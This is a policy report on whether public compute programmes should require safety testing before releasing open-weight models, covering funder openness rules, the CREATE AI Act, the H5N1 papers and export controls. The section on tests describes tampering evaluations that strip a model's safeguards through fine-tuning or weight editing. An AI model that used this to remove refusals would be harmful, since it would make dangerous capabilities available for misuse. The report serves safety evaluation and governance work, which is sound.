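# Open-Science Rules and Safety Testing Before Release for Open-Weight Models Trained on Public Compute

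## Public compute, open weights and testing before release

Several governments give researchers and companies free or subsidised time on supercomputers to train artificial intelligence models. In return, they usually expect recipients to publish papers, data, code and sometimes the trained model itself. Nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it, so some people want safety testing before release. Whether governments should make such testing a condition of the computing time they provide is a small part of the dispute over open AI models, and the answer depends partly on how publicly funded science works.

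### Why states pay for computing time

"Compute" means processing power, which for AI comes mostly from graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. In a public compute programme, a state gives or subsidises computing time for research or AI development. An allocation is the computing time that a programme grants to one project, with its terms and end date.

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 and offers free computing, datasets and models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, reports that the programme has supported more than 800 research projects and is setting up a permanent operations centre for it at San Diego. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits over £1 billion to expanding Britain's AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. The European Union has 19 AI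 Factories, which are centres built around supercomputers suited to AI. *AI Factories*, a web page from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, advertises free computing power and support from these centres for small firms and start-ups.

Public compute matters to universities because their researchers have little access to computing power. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. That same year, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI could identify none from academia. The gap also matters outside universities, because academics have done much of the independent checking of AI systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that companies' growing share of AI supercomputers makes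 this work harder, although researchers with money can still rent time from cloud providers.

Governments also want their own companies to compete. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), Britain's Sovereign AI Fund reported over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours in total. Some governments want to be able to build important AI systems without relying on foreign suppliers, which the British roadmap calls "sovereign capability".

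A programme meant to let scientists check and extend one another's work has a stronger reason to require public results than one meant to build up national companies. For some projects, a public model is itself the goal. The call for proposals in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists "creating open-source foundation models for specific applications" among its focus areas. A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to particular tasks.

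### What a developer can still change after release

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with the files, fairly standard code and enough hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour.

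Developers can release a model in several ways, and each leaves them with a different amount of control.

| Form of release | What other people get | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted release | Access through a service that the developer runs, such as a chatbot or a programming interface | Almost everything. The developer can fix the model for all users at once, add filters, close an account or withdraw the service |
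| Open-weight model | The trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify | Future versions only. Existing copies stay as they are unless their holders choose to update |
| Open-source model | The weights, plus enough of the data and code to study and rebuild the model | No more than with an open-weight model, and others can now train something similar themselves |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, points out that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition of open-source AI, requires the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It does not require the data itself where the developer cannot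 lawfully or practically share it.

The distinction between open-source and open-weight models matters a good deal to science, because other researchers can try to reproduce an open-source model but can only use and probe an open-weight one. It matters much less to control, because the weights alone are enough to alter what a model does. Licences offer limited protection. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military users allegedly adopted although the licence explicitly prohibited it. A developer can also ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to remove the files, which deters casual users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

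A developer can also move through these forms one at a time in a staged release, for example by opening a model to vetted researchers first and to everyone later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) describes how Z.AI, a Chinese developer, did this with its own model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, a wider group then got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The order matters because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards.

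### Tests, and rules about tests

A pre-release test assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the developer publishes the weights. Testers might give the model tasks in biology or computer hacking and score how far it gets, then check whether it refuses plainly malicious requests.

An open-weight model's refusals are weak evidence of safety, because users can often train them away. Testers who want to know what the weights make possible therefore need a tampering test, in which they remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmful examples or editing the weights directly, then run the dangerous tasks again. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that tests which only feed in questions and read the answers give a lower bound on the worst the model could do, while simulated tampering gets closer to the upper bound. OpenAI used this kind of test for gpt-oss, the open-weight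 models it released in August 2025, and reported that the adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach its high capability thresholds, which are measured levels of dangerous ability above which stricter rules apply.

This testing does not by itself delay or prevent a release. A developer could test a model, publish the weights the same day and post the results a week later, and still meet any rule that requires only a report. A testing gate is stronger because it forbids the developer to publish the weights until someone has tested the model. Taken literally, though, it allows release once the test is done, whatever the results. A stricter gate adds a capability threshold and allows release only if the model stays below it. Much of the argument over gates depends on which kind a funder has in mind, since only the stricter one can block a release rather than delay it.

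Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken a draft AI safety bill to US lawmakers. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models and publish the findings. It would also let the government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's request included evaluation gates before deployment. The arrangement now in place in the United States is far looser. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described a government review of new frontier models that is supposed to be voluntary and reportedly exempts US companies' open-weight models.

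Those proposals target AI companies. A condition on public compute would instead apply through the terms of an allocation, and could bind a university department that builds one model in a decade.

Whether a test result is bad enough to justify withholding a model depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk and concluded that research at the time was too limited to characterise it well for open models.

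### One project, from application to release

A hypothetical group of plant pathologists at an American university wants to train a language model on crop-disease papers, field reports and the genomes of plant pathogens for breeders and agricultural advisers anywhere to use. Their department's four GPUs are not enough, so they apply for public compute. The rules of the NAIRR pilot set their schedule.

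In January, the group writes a proposal with an estimate of the GPU hours it needs and submits it by the 15th. Reviewers decide by the end of the month, based on scientific merit and sensible use of the machine. They may not consider how the finished model could be misused. The published criteria for the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for university researchers, covered fit with the priority areas (including biosciences), the project's ambition, and the applicants' experience with GPUs and need for more of them, but not misuse.

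The allocation starts in February and runs for twelve months. By accepting it, the group also accepts an open-science rule, which is a requirement from a funder or programme that a project make its results, data, code or models public. NAIRR's rule, as described to applicants in Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, covers all of a project's products "to the extent possible".

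From March to September, the researchers clean their data, test small versions of the model and then start the main training run. They must send the programme a short progress update after one month and another after six.

Training ends in October. The weights are files on the supercomputer's disks, and nobody outside the group has them. A testing gate would apply from this point and block release until someone had tested the model.

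The group posts its paper in December. The open-science rule applies to the paper, and the group can publish it without waiting for safety testing, because the testing requirement covers release of the weights, not descriptions of the work.

**January again.** The group uploads the weights and code to a public site, sends in a three-page final report, and loses its access to the machine at the end of the month. *The open-science rule applies to the upload too, and so would the gate.*

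This would be an ordinary and rather successful project if the model didn't have to be tested before release. The group has about three months for testing between the end of training and the planned upload. A tampering test means fine-tuning the model, probably several times, on GPU hours that weren't in the proposal. The group also needs someone who can tell a dangerous answer about pathogens from a merely technical one, and who isn't evaluating their own work. Suppose it finds an outside tester with a waiting list, and the results arrive in March. The paper will then have been public for three months with no model for readers to check it against. The group can't easily offer a hosted release in the meantime either, because the computers it would have used belonged to the allocation.

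If the test finds nothing alarming, the group has lost a couple of months and some goodwill. A bad result is harder to handle. If the programme bars release above a capability threshold, the researchers would have to withhold the weights, which would conflict with the open-science rule unless the funder accepts that "to the extent possible" allows an exception for danger. If the programme had required only a report, the group would have uploaded the weights in January and the bad result would have come in March, too late to affect the release.

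A funder could reduce this friction by announcing the test in the call for proposals, so that applicants budget the compute hours and months for it from the start. But planning does not resolve the conflict that follows a bad test result, when one condition of the allocation favours publication and another forbids it.

Any such condition raises three questions. Does requiring tests before release fit the norms of open science, under which researchers publish so that others can find their mistakes, or does it work against the public programme's own purpose? Would the research group, the programme or a public testing body pay for the tests, supply the machine time and bear the delay? Is the irreversibility of release the strongest reason for the requirement, given that released weights are equally impossible to recall when a company has trained them on its own machines?

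## What public funders require to be open, and the exceptions they already make

The crop-disease researchers agreed to make all their products public "to the extent possible", but the rule did not specify whether a model's weights count as a product. Most public compute programmes are similarly unclear. They have strict rules for papers and looser ones for data, but their general terms rarely mention weights. A funder that wanted to require safety testing before release would therefore seldom have to repeal a duty to publish weights, but it would have to decide, often for the first time, what it expects researchers to do with them.

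Funders have also long made exceptions to openness for patents, patient privacy, national security and, in biology, results that could be dangerous. The biology rules come closest to requiring safety testing before release, and their history is not very encouraging.

### What American programmes ask for

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, gave projects six months. Applicants had three pages to describe their work, including where and when they planned to publish. The programme required all results to be "open and publishable", citing NAIRR's "strong public component". The later terms, which Columbia University passes on to its researchers, doubled the usual period to twelve months and added the wider duty that covers project products.

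The extra months matter for testing before release, because a six-month project would have left the plant pathologists almost no time between training and upload. Some NAIRR tracks also set their own dates. *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, from AIM-AHEAD, a network for AI in health research, advertised a track that gave projects eight and a half months. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits in that track, for subjects that included drug discovery.

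The closest thing to a request for weights in NAIRR's terms is the word "products", since a model is plainly a product of a project meant to build one. But neither version of the terms mentions weights or specifies who decides what is "possible". A researcher who withheld a dangerous model could reasonably claim to have complied, and so could one who withheld a harmless model to start a company, at least until the programme objected.

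NAIRR has a route for commercial work. In its first call, it told researchers who expected to create valuable intellectual property to deal directly with the organisations supplying the computers. Applicants also had to declare any export-controlled code, proprietary datasets or personal health information. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) now jointly lead a separate effort for sensitive data, NAIRR Secure. These exceptions depend on what goes into a project or who might profit from it, not on what the finished model could do. The first call favoured safety research, such as work on testing AI systems and protecting them from attack, as a project topic rather than as a check on projects.

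Many of the same researchers hold federal grants, which have their own rules. NSF aims to make the outputs of its research public with "the fewest constraints possible", but its detailed requirements are narrower. According to *Research funder requirements*, an MIT Libraries guide for the university's staff, NSF has since January 2026 required researchers to deposit accepted papers by the time of publication and expected them to share the datasets behind them. Anyone who wants to withhold data has to justify it in the data plan submitted with the proposal. The requirements do not mention model weights. Funders seem to have written these rules with measurements and surveys in mind, so counting weights as data would be a stretch, even though nobody can check a claim about a model's performance without the model.

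The Department of Energy (DOE), whose laboratories run the largest American research supercomputers, already lets users pay to keep their results private. Researchers who win an open allocation, for example through DOE's yearly INCITE competition, use the machines for free in exchange for publishing their results. A company that wants to keep its results private can apply for a proprietary allocation and pay the full cost of the machine time.

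DOE's grant rules contain a less explicit exception. As MIT Libraries describe them, data plans cover only "unclassified and otherwise unrestricted" data. If the government restricted a set of weights, the duty to share data would not apply to them, and researchers would not face the two conflicting conditions that the plant pathologists did.

### Europe, Britain and Switzerland

EuroHPC JU asks users of the EU's AI Factories to acknowledge its computers in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and file a report when their allocation ends. It does not generally require them to publish a model, although individual calls can add conditions.

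According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a notice from the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, start-ups and other small firms can get up to 50,000 GPU hours free through the programme, with approval in four working days. Larger requests wait for one of two monthly cut-off dates. A separate track for science has "an emphasis on ethical AI", but LUMI does not describe any test for this. Four days may be enough to check that a firm is eligible and can use the machine, but not to assess carefully what a model might do, so EuroHPC would have to attach any serious safety condition to a later stage of the project.

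The openness terms of EuroHPC's first large-model competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, covered the model itself. Four European companies won shares of eight million GPU hours in 2024. In return, they had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A winner could therefore publish a paper and keep its weights private.

In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, applies its general policies to academics who use the AI Research Resource with UKRI money. It requires open access to their papers and asks them to share data with as few restrictions as possible. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs the Alps machine, gives researchers free computing time through peer-reviewed calls and expects them to publish. The institutions behind Apertus, a language model trained on Alps, went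 further in 2025 and released the weights, code and training recipe, because that was the purpose of their project rather than a general condition of using the machine.

| Programme | What must be open | Do the terms name weights? | Safety or ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | All results, and project products "to the extent possible" | No | None of the finished model. Sensitive data goes through NAIRR Secure |
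| DOE, open allocations | Results, usually as publications | Not in the general terms | Screening for restricted data and code |
| DOE, proprietary allocations | Nothing, in exchange for full payment | No | Screening for restricted data and code |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | A report to the programme, acknowledgement in papers and help with dissemination | Not in the general terms. Calls vary | "Emphasis on ethical AI" in the science track |
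| EuroHPC Large AI Grand Challenge | The model, for non-commercial use, or the research findings | The model is one of two options | No test before release in the announced terms |
| UK AI Research Resource | Papers and, with exceptions, data, under UKRI policy | Not in UKRI's general policies | Misuse was not among the published criteria of the 2025 university call |
| Swiss Alps | Research results, through publication | Not as a general condition | Scientific and technical review |

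### Do European projects have to publish their models?

This table seems to conflict with a claim in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, a June 2026 study for Open Future and Centrum Cyfrowe, two groups that work on open digital policy. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) wrote that publicly funded projects are "mandated to publish open-source AI models". They acknowledged much uncertainty about what this involves, but reported agreement that it means publishing at least the weights.

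They were writing about copyright and made the claim as background to eight interviews with people from European projects. The evidence from those projects only partly supports it. The team behind GAMS, a family of Slovenian models, has the clearest duty, because Slovenia's law on research and innovation requires it to open-source publicly funded technology. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, must make its model available for commercial use as a condition of funding from the EU's Digital Europe programme. This condition doesn't quite require it to publish the weights, but the consortium has separately committed to publishing everything. In Germany, the publicly funded SOOFI project intends to use open-source licences.

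GPT-NL's Dutch developers release its code and data but not the model itself. They license the model at no charge for research and charge businesses a fee, because they need the income to keep developing it. They also assume that Dutch competition law would forbid them to give away AI built with public funds. Such a ban would be close to the opposite of the duty that Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe.

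The claim holds for some grants and some national laws, but much less well for computing time. Among EuroHPC's calls, the Grand Challenge partly supports it, and the general AI Factories terms do not support it at all. A team with a Slovenian grant and EuroHPC time would have to publish its model because of the grant, while a start-up with only a fast allocation would have to send EuroHPC a report.

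The same interviews show how much a release condition can change a project long before release. EU copyright law has one exception for text mining by research organisations and another that anyone can use unless the copyright holder opts out. The Polish PLLUM consortium consisted entirely of research institutions, so it could have used the research exception. It chose the stricter opt-out exception because it wanted businesses to be able to use the finished model. SOOFI switched to the opt-out exception during the project for similar reasons. Developers who knew from the start that their model faced safety testing before release would probably adjust in the same way, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

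### What Congress put into the CREATE AI Act, and took out

The CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law, and its first version came closer than any current programme to a safety review of publicly supported research. As introduced in March 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have directed NAIRR's managers to set requirements, review applications and audit research for "privacy, ethics, safety, security, and trustworthiness". The audits would have covered AI systems developed with NAIRR's resources. A "significant percentage" of the computing time would have gone to projects mainly about these subjects.

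The bill did not fix a time for the audits or stop anyone from publishing weights before one took place, so it did not create a testing gate. But the managers' power to set requirements might have allowed them to create one without going back to Congress. The bill also planned a commons where researchers would share data, code and models, and a programming interface for "structured access" to AI models. The plant pathologists could have offered their model through an interface like that while they waited for a test result.

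Most of this is missing from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), a full replacement text dated 22 June 2026. It requires NSF to review NAIRR's own resources for ethics, safety and security, but leaves out the review of applications and the audits of users' research. NAIRR's resources include models, so NSF would have to review the crop-disease model if NAIRR added it to its catalogue. The researchers could still upload the same files to a public site without any review. The openness clause is just as narrow, since NSF would encourage open source only for resources "developed to administer the NAIRR". Under the replacement, the whole programme would also depend on NSF's director finding that the pilot has succeeded.

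The House Science Committee described the substitute as "conforming and technical changes", adopted it by voice vote with one amendment on making resources interoperable, and approved the bill 29–0. LegiScan's *US HB2385*, an entry in a legislation tracker, dates the 29–0 vote to 25 June, three days after the draft. Members may have adjusted details in between, but "technical" still seems a poor description of removing the bill's only safety review of users' research.

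The U.S. Senate's version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026) from April, promotes openness more strongly but is no more cautious about safety. It would direct NAIRR's managers to "encourage" open-source release of software developed with NAIRR resources. The bill leaves unclear whether "software" includes model weights, and it includes no safety review of applications or research. Its sponsors nevertheless emphasize safety. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, promised a focus on safety and trustworthiness, and Senator Martin Heinrich called for "the right safeguards" in FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NAIRR might well support safety research under this bill, but the bill itself does not provide those safeguards.

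Neither version is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills the House Science Committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The House sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said Congress could combine parts of the wider AI package into one bill for a vote in December. If the CREATE AI Act has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

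### Default openness, with exceptions

The European Commission sums up its policy on research data as "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Researchers with grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, share their data by default, but they may keep some of it closed to protect privacy, security or their own legitimate interests, including commercial plans. They explain the choice in a data management plan, which they normally write in the first six months and update during the project. Before awarding a grant, the Commission also screens proposals for ethical and security problems, including possible misuse of the results.

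This policy could be applied to weights with very little rewriting. A team could list its future model in the data plan, commit to a pre-release test and describe the result that would make closure "necessary". But the researchers make the first judgement about their own work, and there is no measure of what counts as "necessary". Privacy law provides a standard for datasets of patient records, but the funder would have to provide one for weights.

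The United States has a much firmer default. In 1985, the Reagan administration, worried about Soviet access to American technology, issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

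If national security requires control, classification is the only tool the directive gives agencies. An agency has to consider classifying the work before it makes the award and should review the question periodically afterwards. It may not put other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them. This protects researchers from officials who are alarmed by a manuscript and informally ask them to withhold it.

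An American testing gate would eventually conflict with this directive. Classifying a crop-disease model would be far too restrictive, since uncleared students and foreign colleagues could no longer work on it. A funder could argue that the directive protects scientific information, and that a gate on weights leaves researchers free to publish everything they learned. The universities might reply that the weights are the main product of the research, and the directive's wording would partly support them. It is also unclear how a policy about grants, contracts and cooperative agreements applies to donated machine time. Congress could remove the doubt by putting a gate into a statute, which is one reason the clause missing from the CREATE AI Act matters. A president could also amend the directive.

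### The H5N1 influenza papers

Two papers on bird flu tested this system in 2011. Two NIH-funded teams had made versions of the H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. Both groups had finished their experiments before anyone in government reviewed the danger of publishing the results.

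That autumn, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the manuscripts. On 20 December, NIH announced that the panel had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would allow others to repeat the work. The advice was not binding. The government passed it on as a request, and the editors were willing to comply if scientists with a good reason could still get the missing details.

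In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year. In February, the World Health Organization convened experts in Geneva, who favored publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly build a system to decide who should receive the withheld parts.

The American panel met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

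A testing gate would come at the same awkward point, when the funder has already paid and researchers' careers depend on publication. An ad hoc panel deciding under those conditions reversed itself within about three months. The reversal may have been a sensible response to better information, or the panel may have given in to pressure. The government had no agreed procedure or threshold.

Withholding the details is hard to apply to model weights, because nobody can cleanly remove the dangerous part of a weights file the way an editor can cut a methods section and leave a useful paper. The closer equivalent is restricted access, through a hosted release or for vetted researchers only. The flu case suggests that a funder would need to set this up before the first bad result, since the lack of a working system helped push the decision back towards full publication.

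The panel could learn most of what it needed by reading the two manuscripts, but reviewers of a model have to run it, and for a tampering test they also have to retrain it.

### Reviewing dual-use biology earlier

Before the papers came out, the government had already moved the first review from the manuscript to the project. It did this through a policy issued on 29 March 2012 on "dual use research of concern", meaning life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit or more resistant to treatment. Federal agencies had to look for such projects in the research they funded. A second policy, issued in 2014, required universities to look for them too.

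If an agency could not reduce the risk enough, it could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to redact their publications voluntarily. This repeats the approach of NSDD-189 and adds the option of withdrawing funding. A compute programme can similarly withdraw compute, but doing so has less effect as the project goes on. By the time a model is ready to test, the researchers have used most of their allocation, and the programme can withhold little except the next one.

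The 2024 revision merged these policies with separate rules for pathogens that could cause a pandemic and created two categories of research. Category 1 broadly covers work with listed agents that could produce certain dangerous outcomes, and Category 2 covers work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. The lead researcher first assesses the work when proposing it and keeps watching for changes. A review body at the university checks that assessment and helps draft a plan to reduce the risk. The funding agency must approve the plan. Category 2 work also needs a review at the government department level.

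That policy took effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready, and allowed agencies to bar violators from life-sciences grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, which left universities following both the 2024 text and the pause. Researchers have struggled to tell which version of the policy applies to them, which is a caution for anyone who hopes to copy the biology system.

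Parts of its basic design carry over to AI. A short list of triggers lets most projects go ahead without a review, and the people who know the work best make the first assessment, which someone else then checks. A compute programme could ask each applicant whether the model will learn from pathogen genomes or be able to design proteins. The plant pathologists would answer yes to the question about genomes, and the programme would review their project more closely in January, instead of the problem being discovered the following winter.

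The biggest difference is that reviewers can recognise a listed virus in a proposal but cannot assess a model's abilities at that stage, because the model does not exist yet and training may produce abilities nobody planned. The compute thresholds in the EU AI Act are one attempt at a trigger that officials can check early, though computing power is only a rough guide to danger. An early review of topics and data could reduce the number of models that need testing, but it could not replace the test.

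A small section of the 2024 policy also applies to AI. It encourages, but does not require, institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models directly enabling someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A condition on public compute could make this oversight mandatory for researchers who use public machines, without changing the rest of the policy.

### Export controls and published weights

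The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not control unclassified technology and software that have been published without restrictions on further distribution. Posting files on a public website counts as publication, so a university that lets anyone download its model's weights normally needs no export licence, even though people in every country can get a copy.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the first export controls specifically for model weights. They covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the controls and not enforce them in the meantime.

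The government has since used export law to restrict hosted models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. A developer could not have done this with weights already on other people's computers. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

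The exemption for published material has limits. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has kept control over certain files for 3D-printing guns even after someone posts them online, if a machine could use them directly to make the weapon. The department distinguished between information that a person reads and a file that works once a user loads it into a machine. Weights are arguably closer to the gun file than to a scientific paper. The gun rule is therefore a possible template for controlling a very dangerous set of weights, though it covers one narrow kind of object and provides no method for judging a general-purpose model.

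The Dutch government was stricter about publication in the H5N1 case. It treated sending the manuscript to *Science* as an export of controlled technology that required a licence, which Fouchier obtained under protest in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

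American universities depend on a further exclusion, for fundamental research. Unclassified technology and software from such research are exempt from export controls even before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. If they accept a restriction on publication, they can lose the exclusion until the restriction ends. During that time, showing controlled technology to a foreign student in the same laboratory can count as an export.

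The wording of a testing gate could therefore have unintended consequences. A rule that only requires researchers to run a test before release looks like a short delay, but one that forbids release above a capability threshold looks more like a restriction on publication, and it might apply from the day the group signs for its allocation. This would make no practical difference for most university models, because no export control covers them. But the June 2026 directive came as a letter to one company about two named models, so a group cannot be sure that its own model will stay free of export controls. A funder could lower the risk by applying the gate only to the weights and stating in the terms that researchers remain free to publish their papers, methods and test results.

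## The case for open release without a testing gate

The people most likely to object to a testing gate see open release as the purpose of public funding, or as a safety measure in itself. Few of them have written about testing gates on public compute. They mostly argue against government bans or restrictions on open weights, which are blunter than a gate, so some of their arguments apply only partly to one.

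### The July 2026 letter

The best-known statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft organised and published on 24 July. Reported numbers of signatories differ, mainly because the list kept growing. The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026) reported 25 at launch, *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations a day later. Google and OpenAI were missing at launch but are on the later list, which does not include Anthropic.

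The number of signatories overstates how much independent support the letter has. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, signed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two investors that led its creation. No universities signed, although the letter names them among the beneficiaries of open weights.

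The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions". They want the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. The letter does not address testing before release, so a company could sign it and still support a rule requiring a test report. But the signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and a testing gate would apply before a model had harmed anyone.

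The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for enterprise software companies, takes a similar position. Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), wants organisations to remain free to choose between open and closed models. She also asks governments to fund shared evaluation frameworks and tools for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A public testing body would need much the same frameworks and tools.

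### What the public pays for should be public

Taxpayers have already paid for the supercomputer and often for the researchers' salaries. If the model stays private, they may have to pay again to use it or to have a second team train something similar.

André Martins, who works on machine translation at the University of Lisbon and with the company Unbabel, has trained several models on European public machines. In a talk at EuroHPC's annual summit, *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (Martins, 2025), he recommended that the EU's AI Factories "encourage / require open science", meaning open models, data and code. He could point to EuroLLM, a family of models covering all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, which had used 1.68 million GPU hours on a public supercomputer and passed 300,000 downloads. Unbabel also built a commercial product on this line of work, so openness had not stopped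 a company from using it.

In *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project behind the Firefox browser, proposed that open-source AI projects seeking EU money should at least meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and that projects that are more open should get more funding and compute. Open Future, one of the two groups behind Drabczyk and Tarkowski's copyright study, campaigns for publicly funded AI as a digital commons.

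The principle is a good reason to let the public benefit from a model, but it doesn't settle when to release the model or what should happen first. The taxpayers who paid for the model would also suffer if someone misused it. One of the standards Baker would reward, from the Digital Public Goods Alliance, already includes "responsible AI considerations" alongside its requirement for open data. A funder could reasonably add a test report to a scheme like hers.

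If the gate requires only a test, the public gets the same model a few months later. A gate with a capability threshold is harder to reconcile with the open-science principle, because a programme could use a million GPU hours to train a model that nobody outside the project may download. The funder could ask for a hosted release instead, but someone would have to keep paying for the computers.

### What researchers do with weights

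A researcher who wants to replicate a result from a hosted model depends on the company keeping that version online. With the weights, she can run the same model years later. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, need to see the numbers it computes along the way, which hosted services rarely show. Safety researchers also need to alter models, for instance to test whether a new safeguard survives fine-tuning. Released weights let a department with four GPUs study a model it could never have trained.

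Open weights also let researchers build on one another's work. Martins and his colleagues built Tower, a family of translation models, from an existing language model. They trained it on another 20 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, to improve its grasp of several languages, and then fine-tuned it on translation tasks. They needed the original model's weights to do this. Martins reported that Tower won eight of eleven language pairs in a 2024 competition judged by people, against rivals that included GPT-4 and DeepL.

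Very little of this work has to begin on the day training ends. A replication study is still useful if it starts in April instead of January, and a developer could give some researchers access while testing continues. But I don't expect vetted access to replace publication, because a selection committee will find it easier to approve a famous laboratory than an unknown student.

 

Delay also does harm in a fast-moving field. Martins complained in the same talk that peer review of applications was too slow, and that a six-month wait for an allocation "kills EU's competitiveness". A queue for testing would add a second wait at the end of the project. A funder that promises a short delay would therefore need to set a deadline for the testers as well as the researchers.

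### Dependence on a few firms or countries

Organisations that build on a hosted model can lose access to it because of someone else's decision. Baker's example is the US government order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two Claude models. The government lifted the controls within weeks, but European users had no say in either decision. They could have kept running an open-weight model on their own machines throughout.

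American supporters of open weights worry more about monopoly. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reported that more than 200 start-ups wrote to the Trump administration two days before the Microsoft letter. They argued that restricting access to foreign models could weaken young companies and leave the largest AI firms with a monopoly. Cost is part of the same concern. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that BSA had cited lower AI costs across industries.

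The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees open models as protection against a government that might interfere with access to information or services. It also cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90% of closed models' performance, which suggests that users give up less by choosing them than they once did.

These are good reasons for a country to have open models, but a ministry choosing software for the next ten years can wait three months for a test. Cato's concern about government power leads to a better objection, which is that officials who can hold a model back for testing might also hold it back because they dislike its output or want to protect its competitors. A funder could limit that danger by publishing the tests and the grounds for refusal before anyone applies, and by allowing the release if the testers miss their deadline.

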